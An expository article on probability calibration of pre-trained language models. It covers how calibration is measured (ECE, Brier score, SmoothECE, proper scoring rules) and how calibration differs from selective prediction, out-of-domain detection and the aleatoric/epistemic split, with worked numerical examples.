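# Probability calibration of pre-trained language models, and how it differs from selective prediction and out-of-domain detection

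## What a language model's probabilities are, and three things they are used for

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A user can use these probabilities to calculate the model's confidence in an answer, such as 0.9 for the answer that a film review is favourable. Probability calibration is how closely these confidences match how often the answers are correct. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 are correct.

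People use a model's probabilities for different purposes. A doctor weighing a risky treatment needs the probability itself. An engineer who wants to send hard questions to a person only needs to know which answers are least likely to be right. Someone who runs a model on text from a new source wants a warning when that text is unlike anything in the training data. A model with trustworthy probabilities may not serve all three purposes equally well, and researchers treat them as separate problems: calibration, selective prediction and out-of-domain detection.

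### From scores to probabilities

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a raw score, or logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the logits do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score, which makes every value positive, and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, which makes the results add up to 1. With K options and scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of option k is

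p_k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

Here T is the temperature, a positive number that divides every score before the exponentials. The plain softmax has T = 1.

If three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at temperature 1 are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. The top option therefore has a probability of 7.389 / 11.107 = 0.665. At temperature 2, the scores are halved to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top option's probability falls to 0.506. A temperature below 1 raises it above 0.665.

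| Temperature | Option with score 2 | Option with score 1 | Option with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

The options rank in the same order in every row, so changing the temperature changes the model's confidence but not its top option, and therefore not its accuracy. As T grows, each probability approaches 1/K, and as T shrinks towards zero, the top option's probability approaches 1. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature is the only linear adjustment of the scores that never changes the model's choice. They also show that a user who can see the probabilities but not the logits can get the same result by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling.

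(Temperature has two quite different uses, which are easy to confuse. Someone generating text sets it by hand to make the output more or less varied. Someone correcting a model's confidence fits it to labelled data, a procedure that comes up later under fine-tuning.)

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the top option the same probability, 0.665, as scores of 2, 1 and 0. A softmax probability is therefore relative to the other options, and the probabilities add up to 1 even when every option is wrong.

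### Three kinds of model, and where to read the confidence

A base model has only been pre-trained, meaning trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A fine-tuned classifier is a base model trained further on labelled examples to choose among fixed labels. This two-stage training was standard around 2020, when *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) described it for models such as BERT and T5, which was pre-trained on 745 gigabytes of text. A post-trained model, such as a chat assistant, is a base model trained further to follow instructions, usually with human preferences or reinforcement learning (training by reward).

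A fine-tuned classifier outputs one logit per label. The softmax turns these logits into probabilities, and the largest probability is the classifier's confidence.

A base model assigns probabilities to the tokens in its vocabulary, not to a set of answer labels. If a multiple-choice prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, each answer is a single token, so the probabilities of those four tokens at the next position serve as the model's distribution over the answers. Open questions are harder. One can use the probability of the entire answer, which *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, even if the answer is correct. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give about 0.60. The probability of one answer is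 also split among its possible wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the capital of France, where "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" have the same meaning but different probabilities.

Their remedy is to sample many answers to the same question at temperature 1, have a second language model reduce each to a short standard form, and count how often each form appears. Semantic confidence is the share of samples that have the most common meaning. If 7 out of 10 samples reduce to "Paris", the semantic confidence in Paris is 0.7.

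All of these readings also work on a post-trained model if its owner lets users see the token probabilities, and sampling works even without them. Users can also ask a model that follows instructions how confident it is. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes prompts that elicit this verbalised confidence as a phrase such as "most probably" or a figure such as "85%". The "85%" is itself generated text, and the softmax does not force it to match the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The survey also describes an intermediate method, P(True). The model first produces an answer, then a second prompt asks whether that answer is true or false, and the probability of the token "True" is used as the confidence.

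So a model can have several confidence scores for the same answer, and these can differ. A finding that a model is calibrated applies only to one way of obtaining the score. Mattei and Loureiro therefore distinguish next-token calibration from semantic calibration, which concerns the answers to questions.

### Calibration, stated exactly

The usual formal definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value c between 0 and 1,

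P(correct | confidence = c) = c

In words: collect all the answers that the model gives with confidence c, and the proportion of correct ones among them is c. Out of 100 answers with confidence 0.7, about 70 should be right. If only 55 are right the model is overconfident at that level, and if 85 are right it is underconfident. (The "about" matters. Chance alone would often move the count of a perfectly calibrated model by four or five in either direction.)

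A single answer therefore cannot show whether a model is calibrated. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, quote an explanation that Britain's Met Office used to give on its website: if the forecast is an 80% chance of rain and your garden stays dry, the forecast was not wrong, because it never said rain was certain. Only the results from many such days can show that the forecasts are miscalibrated. A language model also has to be tested on many answers, and the result depends on which questions are chosen, because the probability in the definition is an average over some population of questions. A model may well be calibrated on trivia and overconfident on arithmetic. Two answers rarely have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group answers with similar confidences and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. This comparison is the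 basis of the expected calibration error (ECE).

The definition above considers only the answer the model gives, but a stricter one considers the whole distribution. Suppose a model reads the notes of 100 patients and assigns the same probabilities to each of them: 0.7 for a harmless virus, 0.25 for a bacterial infection and 0.05 for meningitis. If 70 of the patients have the virus, the top answer is calibrated, even if the other 30 all have meningitis. Calibration of the whole distribution, which Silva Filho and colleagues call multiclass calibration, would also require about 25 bacterial infections and 5 cases of meningitis. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) says the stricter form could matter in safety-critical uses, where the right action depends on unlikely outcomes with severe consequences as well as on the most likely one.

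An intermediate form, classwise calibration, considers each label separately. Among all patients to whom the model assigns a 5% chance of meningitis, whatever probabilities it assigns to other diagnoses, 5% should have it. When a model is classwise calibrated, its top answers are usually calibrated too, but not always. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a set of 40 cases in which every label passes the classwise test, yet the 20 top answers with confidence 0.4 are right only 35% of the time. This can happen because the test pools cases in which a label's probability of 0.4 is the highest with cases in which another label has 0.6.

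Calibration of the top answer can also hide errors that cancel out. For example, a classifier might label half of a set of news stories "sport" and half "politics", always with confidence 0.7, and be right for 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. It is right 70% of the time overall, so it counts as calibrated, but its confidence is too low for the first group and too high for the second. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes requiring confidence to match accuracy separately for each predicted label. Most studies still measure the plain top-answer version, partly because many systems report only their top answer and its confidence.

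### Three tasks, three questions

Calibration concerns how likely an answer is to be right. A model assigns each answer a probability, and it is well calibrated if answers with a given probability are right that often.

Selective prediction means deciding which answers a system should withhold. The operator picks a threshold, and the system gives the answers whose score reaches it and abstains on the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs that still get an answer. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), describes the usual check, which is to raise the threshold step by step and see whether the accuracy of the remaining answers goes up. With a random score, accuracy would stay flat. Selective prediction only needs correct answers to tend to score above wrong ones. A typical correct answer can score 0.9 or 0.2, as long as the threshold is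 adjusted to match. Geng and colleagues similarly distinguish relative confidence, which only has to rank answers, from absolute confidence, which has to match the true accuracy.

Out-of-domain detection tries to identify inputs that are unlike the training data. It also uses a score and a threshold, but it does not depend on whether the model's answer is correct. If a classifier is trained on film reviews, a perfect detector should flag a restaurant review even if the classifier labels it correctly, and accept a film review even if the classifier gets it wrong. The task assumes a line between inputs inside and outside the domain, which is not always obvious. For example, a blog post about a film may or may not count as a film review. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) objects to explicit detection for this reason and prefers calibration as the more general approach, because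 it can handle inputs that vary gradually from familiar to unfamiliar.

A distinction between two sources of uncertainty underlies all three tasks. Aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how much anyone learns, because the input does not determine the outcome. Liu and colleagues give the example "What is the capital of this country?", which no model could answer without knowing which country is meant. Epistemic uncertainty can be removed by more data or a better model. An example is a model's uncertainty about the capital of a country that its training text barely mentions.

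### Where the ideas come from

Weather forecasters worked on calibration long before computer scientists did. In 1920 the American forecaster Cleve Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability and counted how often it then rained. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed the squared-error score that now bears his name and tabulated 85 forecasts in the same way. It had rained after only half of the forecasts that gave at least an 80% chance of rain, and he advised the forecaster to adjust his scale. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported from programmes in the United States that forecasters could give reliable probabilities.

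A 2005 study found that neural networks were well calibrated on tasks with two labels, but in 2017 Guo and colleagues found that newer, more accurate networks were badly overconfident. On a standard set of photographs in 100 categories, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 5 percentage points for a small network of a 1990s design and 16.5 points for a modern one with 110 layers. That result started much of the current work, and researchers soon tested the calibration of pre-trained language models too.

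*Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing* (Fisch, Jia and Schuster, 2022), a tutorial at the computational linguistics conference COLING, has an early part on calibration, covering its definition in terms of frequency, its measures and some simple ways to correct miscalibration. Selective prediction and out-of-domain detection come three parts later, under one heading, after Bayesian methods and conformal prediction (a technique that outputs a set of answers with a guarantee that the right one is usually among them).

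## How calibration is measured

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 100 with a confidence of 0.9 and 100 with a confidence of 0.6. It gets 80 of the first group and 60 of the second right, so it is overconfident at 0.9 and calibrated at 0.6. Researchers usually want a single number for calibration so that they can compare models, but the main measures can give different results even on an example this small.

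### The reliability diagram and ECE

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6, and plots one point for each bin. The horizontal axis shows the bin's average confidence, and the vertical axis shows its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The 200 answers give one point at (0.6, 0.6), on the diagonal, and one at (0.9, 0.8), below it.

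Even a calibrated model's points rarely land exactly on the diagonal, because each bin holds a limited number of answers. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) therefore draws a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated model's points would usually stray by chance. With 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, a 90% band runs from about 0.85 to 0.95. The example's 0.80 is well outside this band, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

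The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With N answers in M bins,

ECE = (n₁/N) × |acc₁ − conf₁| + … + (n_M/N) × |acc_M − conf_M|

where n₁ is the number of answers in bin 1, acc₁ is the share of them that are right, and conf₁ is their average confidence. In words: take each point's vertical distance from the diagonal, weight it by the bin's share of the answers, and add up the results. For the 200 answers,

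ECE = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05

The model's confidence is off by 5 percentage points on average. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so the diagram is needed to tell whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins. For each answer, take the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then average over all the answers. A right answer at 0.9 costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one costs 0.9² = 0.81. At 0.6 the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. The example adds up to

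80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81 + 60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36 = 41

and dividing by 200 gives a Brier score of 0.205. Lower is better.

This number is hard to interpret on its own, because it mixes calibration with other things. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out how to separate them:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + outcome variance

0.205 = 0.005 − 0.01 + 0.21

Miscalibration is calculated like ECE, except that the gaps between confidence and accuracy are squared before they are averaged. The gap is 0.1 for half of the answers and zero for the rest, so the miscalibration is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005.

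Resolution is how much accuracy differs between the confidence levels. The model is right 70% of the time overall, but 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.9 and 60% of the time when it is 0.6. Both accuracies differ from the overall accuracy by 0.1, so the resolution is 0.1² = 0.01. The formula subtracts resolution because higher resolution is better, since it means the confidences help a user tell more reliable answers from less reliable ones.

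Outcome variance is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In weather forecasting, it depends only on the weather, so no forecaster can change it. When a language model rates its own answers, the outcome is whether the answer is right, so outcome variance depends on the model's accuracy and is only 0.0475 at 95% accuracy. A model can therefore have a better Brier score than another just because it is more accurate, even if it is worse calibrated.

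Rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, show why the split is useful. Dimitriadis and colleagues scored four sets of forecasts for 86 days between July and September 2016. The European weather centre's forecast, which they describe as world-leading, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from forecasting the period's overall frequency of rain every day. But it separated wet days from dry ones fairly well, with the second-highest resolution of the four (0.044). Its poor score came from a miscalibration of 0.066, which recalibration could largely repair.

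Replacing every confidence in the 200 answers with the model's average accuracy, 0.7, lowers ECE from 0.05 to zero, because 140 of the 200 answers are right. Resolution also drops to zero, because a user can no longer tell that one half of the answers is more reliable than the other. The Brier score worsens slightly, from 0.205 to 0.21. Changing only the 0.9s, to 0.8, also brings ECE to zero, but it leaves resolution unchanged and improves the Brier score to 0.20. ECE is therefore the same after both changes, although only the second is useful. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give a similar example of a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a collection of half cats and half dogs, which is calibrated but not very useful.

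(Murphy's split is exact if a model uses only a few distinct confidences, as here. Most models give nearly every answer a different one, and then bins are needed again. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that a binned split is exact only for the score one gets after replacing each confidence with its bin's average. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead fit the curve of accuracy against confidence that best matches the data without ever going down, a method called isotonic regression, and count the resulting improvement in the Brier score as miscalibration. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), which uses this method, cautions that the fit can be optimistic on finite samples. The curve partly follows chance patterns, so miscalibration and resolution both tend to come out too high.)

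### Proper scoring rules

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. For example, a forecaster who believes that an answer has a 0.8 chance of being right can expect no better score under a proper rule than the one she gets by stating 0.8.

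The Brier score is strictly proper. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. If she states 0.9 when the correct probability is 0.8, her expected penalty rises from 0.16 to 0.17.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than the squared difference, a forecaster who believes 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.32 if she says 0.8 but only 0.20 if she says 1, so she does better by exaggerating. Counting wrong yes-or-no predictions is proper but not strictly proper. The penalty depends only on which side of one half the forecast is on, so she can say 0.99 instead of 0.8 without increasing her expected penalty.

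Log loss, the quantity that pre-training minimises, is another strictly proper rule. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the true probability is 0.8, her expected penalty is 0.50 for stating 0.8, 0.54 for stating 0.9, and 0.93 for stating 0.99. The expected Brier penalties for the same forecasts are 0.16, 0.17 and 0.20, so log loss penalises near-certainty much more heavily. Log loss is infinite for a forecaster who states 1 and is wrong.

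*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the first general description of proper scoring rules to 1956. In the 1970s, meteorologists, economists and psychologists developed these rules into a standard way to assess forecasts. People have also long used them to elicit honest opinions.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a developer can bring it close to zero by giving every answer the average accuracy as its confidence. Milder versions of the problem also arise unintentionally. Histogram binning, a recalibration method, replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data, which is almost exactly what ECE compares confidence against. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) applied this method in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* to a classifier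 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but the error computed separately for each label fell only from 0.224 to 0.181.

Proper scores have the opposite weakness, in that they do not isolate calibration. The original 200 answers have a better Brier score than the constant 0.7 but worse calibration. Reporting both kinds of measure makes sense.

### Where ECE goes wrong

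ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.82, of which 90 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.88, of which 80 are right. It is underconfident by 8 points on the first group and overconfident by 8 points on the second. With ten bins of equal width, all 200 answers fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the errors cancel and ECE is zero. With 15 bins of equal width, a boundary at 0.867 separates the two groups, and ECE is 0.08.

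Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error in this way but can never add any. They then tested how much it hides in practice, using an ImageNet classifier that they had already recalibrated. With 15 bins, which Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, describe as the most popular choice, the error appeared to be about 0.02. Finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large. (These figures use a squared version of the error, but the pattern was the same for ECE.)

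Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each, so chance has a larger effect on the measured gaps. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers at 0.7, it should get 14 right, but the actual count will differ from 14 by 1.6 on average, which is a gap of 0.08. With 2,000 answers in the bin, the average gap shrinks to about 0.008. Because ECE adds up absolute gaps, chance deviations in different bins cannot cancel out, and a perfectly calibrated model can appear to be off by several percentage points.

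Roelofs and colleagues measured this effect by simulating a model that was perfectly calibrated by construction, with confidences distributed like those of a real image classifier. They drew a million samples of 200 examples each. With 15 bins, the measured ECE was systematically well above zero. They also found that the best number of bins grows with the number of examples, so no fixed number suits every test.

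These choices can change a study's conclusions. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for one set of the Niamey forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies in which the number of bins affected which of two models looked better calibrated.

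They also point out that ECE can change sharply when confidences barely move, even with unlimited data and no bins. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and half of the answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. Raising the confidence to 0.501 for the right answers and lowering it to 0.499 for the wrong ones increases ECE to 0.499, because all the answers at 0.501 are right and all those at 0.499 are wrong. Binning does not fix this, because the result then depends on the number of equal-width bins. An odd number puts both groups in the middle bin and gives zero, while an even number puts a boundary at 0.5 and gives about one half.

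### Equal-mass bins and SmoothECE

Equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers, are a simple improvement on bins of equal width. With equal-width bins, most of a confident network's answers fall at the top of the range, and Nixon and colleagues note that one or two bins then typically contribute most of the ECE. When they varied the number of bins from 10 to 50, equal-mass bins ranked recalibration methods more consistently. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins also gave estimates closer to the true calibration error. The drawback is that a confident model's few low-confidence answers may all share one wide bin, where overconfidence and underconfidence can still cancel out.

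Roelofs and colleagues also propose choosing the number of equal-mass bins by adding bins as long as accuracy does not fall from any bin to the next. They tested their measure on ten image classifiers, using it to pick the best of three recalibration methods for each. It picked the right method for seven classifiers, while standard ECE did so for three.

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) introduced SmoothECE, which replaces the bins with a sliding average. It first subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, which gives +0.1 for a right answer at 0.9 confidence and −0.9 for a wrong one. At every point on the confidence scale, it then averages these differences over the nearby answers, with bell-curve weights so that the closest answers count most. Finally, it takes the absolute value at each point and averages these values along the scale, with more weight where there are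 more answers.

Like a bin, a bell curve that is too narrow gives mostly noise, and one that is too wide lets opposite errors cancel. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the measured error never rises as the curve gets wider, so exactly one width equals the error it produces. They define SmoothECE as that value. A computer can find it quickly by trial and error, so the user doesn't have to choose a width.

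The table compares the measures on the three examples so far.

| Answers | ECE, 10 equal-width bins | ECE, 15 equal-width bins | SmoothECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 0.9 (80 right) and 100 at 0.6 (60 right) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 at 0.82 (90 right) and 100 at 0.88 (80 right) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 100 at 0.501 (all right) and 100 at 0.499 (all wrong) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.02 |

Błasiok and colleagues argue that a calibration measure should follow the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to the confidences that would make the model perfectly calibrated. In the last row that distance is 0.001, since moving every confidence to 0.5 is enough, so by this standard 0.02 is a better value than 0.50. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that SmoothECE is always at least half of this distance and at most twice its square root. These bounds are loose. For a distance of 0.01, SmoothECE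 could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.2. Błasiok and colleagues had already proved that some looseness of this kind is unavoidable for any measure that uses only the predictions and the outcomes.

Researchers now use SmoothECE on language models. Nakkiran and colleagues, for example, report it alongside the reliability diagrams in their study of semantic confidence. It shares one limitation with ECE, which is that a constant 0.7 still gets a perfect result in the 200-answer example. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) makes a related complaint about the smoothed diagrams. They do not show how informative the confidences are, which made it hard to choose between two recalibration methods. (The name is also ambiguous. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, there is a different metric called Smooth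 ECE that uses a fixed width of 0.01.)

### Average confidence on right and on wrong answers

In addition to ECE, *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports two numbers, called calibration errors. The first is 1 minus the average confidence on right answers, and the second is the average confidence on wrong answers. Chen, Yuan and colleagues report them because a user may reject a right answer if its confidence is low, or accept a wrong one if its confidence is high. They expect a calibrated model to score low on both.

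To check this expectation on the 200 answers, the last row of the table below adds an imaginary model that gives each of the 140 right answers a confidence of 0.8 and each of the 60 wrong ones a confidence of 0.2.

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | 1 − average confidence on right answers | Average confidence on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
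| Recalibrated: 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 if right, 0.2 if wrong | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Contrary to the expectation, the two perfectly calibrated models have high values in both columns, and the model with the lowest values is the worst calibrated of the four. That model is badly underconfident in the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence, which are always right. Recalibrating the original model also makes one of its two values worse.

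A calibrated model has to be confident in some wrong answers. If it gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, about 10 of them should be wrong. Calibration also links the average confidence on right answers to the average confidence on wrong ones, because the average over all answers must equal the accuracy. Suppose a calibrated model is right 90% of the time and its average confidence on right answers is 0.95. Its average confidence on wrong answers then has to be 0.45, since 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9. To average close to 1 on right answers and close to 0 on wrong ones, a model would need to separate the two almost perfectly, which is a matter of resolution.

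So this pair of numbers does not measure calibration, and a rise in confidence on wrong answers is not by itself evidence that calibration has got worse. The numbers still matter to users, because someone who accepts every answer above a confidence threshold would want to know how confident the model is when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues partly rely on them to conclude that fine-tuned models do not learn to become calibrated, but their ECE results are better evidence for that conclusion.

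### What developers publish

All the measures above require only a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that most current benchmarks already supply both, so developers could report calibration immediately. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score, leaderboards to add a column for it, and peer reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw, much like leaving out basic training settings.

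Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine documents include results on dozens of benchmarks, but none includes calibration. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, an earlier model, did include it. They describe their review as an illustration, not a complete survey, and say they may have missed isolated cases. Their position paper has no new experiments, so it remains an open question whether publishing calibration results would lead to better-calibrated models. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) say that academic research on semantic confidence has also neglected calibration and mostly measured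 ranking.

One reason to publish calibration measurements is that people and programs act on a model's confidence without checking it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention models that grade other models' answers, models that write training data for their successors, and chains of agents in which one agent builds on another's overconfident mistake. All of these could go wrong if the confidences are inaccurate, and outsiders currently cannot look up how inaccurate they are.

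One of their arguments needs a correction, because calibration alone does not flag a model's errors. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time, and say that the one whose confidence tracks its correctness is more useful because its errors are flagged. But a model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence does not distinguish its errors from its right answers. Listing ECE on a leaderboard would also encourage developers to optimise it. Listing the Brier score as well would expose models that achieve a low ECE by giving every answer the same confidence. Readers would also need the number of answers and the type of bins to know how far to trust a small difference.

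They would also need to know which confidence the developer tested, such as token probabilities or verbalised confidence. Researchers have established ways to decide which answers are correct for multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code. For open-ended writing, where many responses are acceptable, they have not agreed on how to define correctness or confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense leave that problem to further research, but do not think reporting on the simpler tasks should wait for it.

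## What kind of uncertainty a calibrated probability expresses

When a calibrated model gives answers with a confidence of 0.5, half of them are wrong. The uncertainty may be aleatoric for some questions, because they have no settled answer, and epistemic for others, because they have a clear answer that the model never learned, but calibration measures treat both kinds alike.

Researchers often describe a calibrated probability as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues write in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) that temperature scaling can give a softmax classifier both good calibration and good estimates of aleatoric uncertainty on inputs like its training data. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) quotes a stronger claim from 2020, that the spread of the softmax probabilities reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty. That claim is true under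 a condition that a calibration test cannot check.

### Two coins

A calibrated probability can express either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one bag holds fair coins and another holds trick coins, half with two heads and half with two tails. Someone draws a coin, tosses it once and puts it back, and a forecaster who has not seen the coin states the probability of heads. She should say 0.5 for either bag, and she is calibrated for both because about half of the tosses come up heads over many draws. Her uncertainty about a fair coin is aleatoric, because examining the coin would not help her predict the toss. With a trick coin it is epistemic, because she could know the result in advance by looking at both sides.

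The difference shows up if we split the variance of the outcome (heads = 1, tails = 0). Let q be the chance of heads for the particular coin drawn, which the forecaster does not know. Then

variance of the outcome = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q)

where E is the average over the coins in the bag. The first term is the randomness that would remain if she knew q, which is the aleatoric part. The second is how much q varies from coin to coin, which is the epistemic part. The table adds a third bag, of bent coins that favour one side.

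| Bag | Possible values of q | Aleatoric part, E[q(1 − q)] | Epistemic part, Var(q) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bent coins | 0.3 or 0.7, equally often | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Trick coins | 0 or 1, equally often | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The total is also the Brier score of a forecaster who always says 0.5. It is the same in every row, so neither her calibration nor her Brier score can show which bag the coins came from.

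Suppose that two more people forecast the trick coins. One gets a tip that is right 80% of the time, and says 0.8 or 0.2 accordingly. The other sees both sides of each coin and says 1 or 0. All three forecasters are perfectly calibrated, although their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.16 and 0. In Murphy's decomposition, these scores differ only because of resolution. Calibration therefore requires a forecaster's probabilities to be right given the information she uses, but doesn't require her to use all the information she could have found.

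The same split shows when a calibrated probability does equal the aleatoric part. Take all the inputs to which a calibrated model assigns the probability p. Their average q is p, and so

p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

with both terms calculated over those inputs. The variance cannot be negative, so p(1 − p) is never smaller than the average aleatoric part. The two are equal only if q is the same for all of these inputs, in which case p is the true probability for each input separately.

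For example, a model might give many film reviews a 0.7 probability of being favourable. If each review is so mixed that 70% of readers would call it favourable, the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If 70% of the reviews are plainly favourable and the rest are plainly sarcastic, but the model cannot detect sarcasm, the uncertainty is all epistemic. The model is calibrated in both cases. A model that has learned everything its input reveals about the outcome has only aleatoric uncertainty. A real classifier may come close to this with plenty of training data from the same source, but its calibration is not evidence that it has.

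Aleatoric uncertainty depends on what counts as the input. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even a fair toss would be partly predictable to someone who knew the coin's full physical state. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that, in practice, measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that more examples with only the original features would not. For a language model, the input is the text it is given, so its aleatoric uncertainty is whatever that text leaves undetermined.

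### What a text leaves open

Words can be ambiguous. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, give the example of *canali*, which the Italian astronomer Schiaparelli reported on Mars in 1877. The word can mean either channels or canals, and the wrong translation started a lasting legend about irrigation. Many tasks also have several good outputs. In translation, for example, one sentence can have several equivalent renderings (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing*).

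Questions often lack a detail that the answer depends on. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of when the first Harry Potter film came out, which differs by country. The paper cites a 2020 study that found similar ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. Some outcomes also can't be determined from the text. For example, a patient's notes may not contain enough information to tell whether she will return to hospital.

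A base model predicts the next token, and most text can continue in more than one way. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) compares the prompts "Vänern is the largest lake in" and "Vänern is". The first has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that spreads its probability over several lacks knowledge. The second has many, so even a model that knew everything about Swedish lakes would spread its probability among them.

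### When people disagree about the label

Annotators also disagree with each other, and not always by mistake. In natural language inference, for example, they decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers usually keep the label that most annotators chose and count a model's answer as correct if it matches. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) argues that calibration scores based on this majority label are misleading when annotators disagree.

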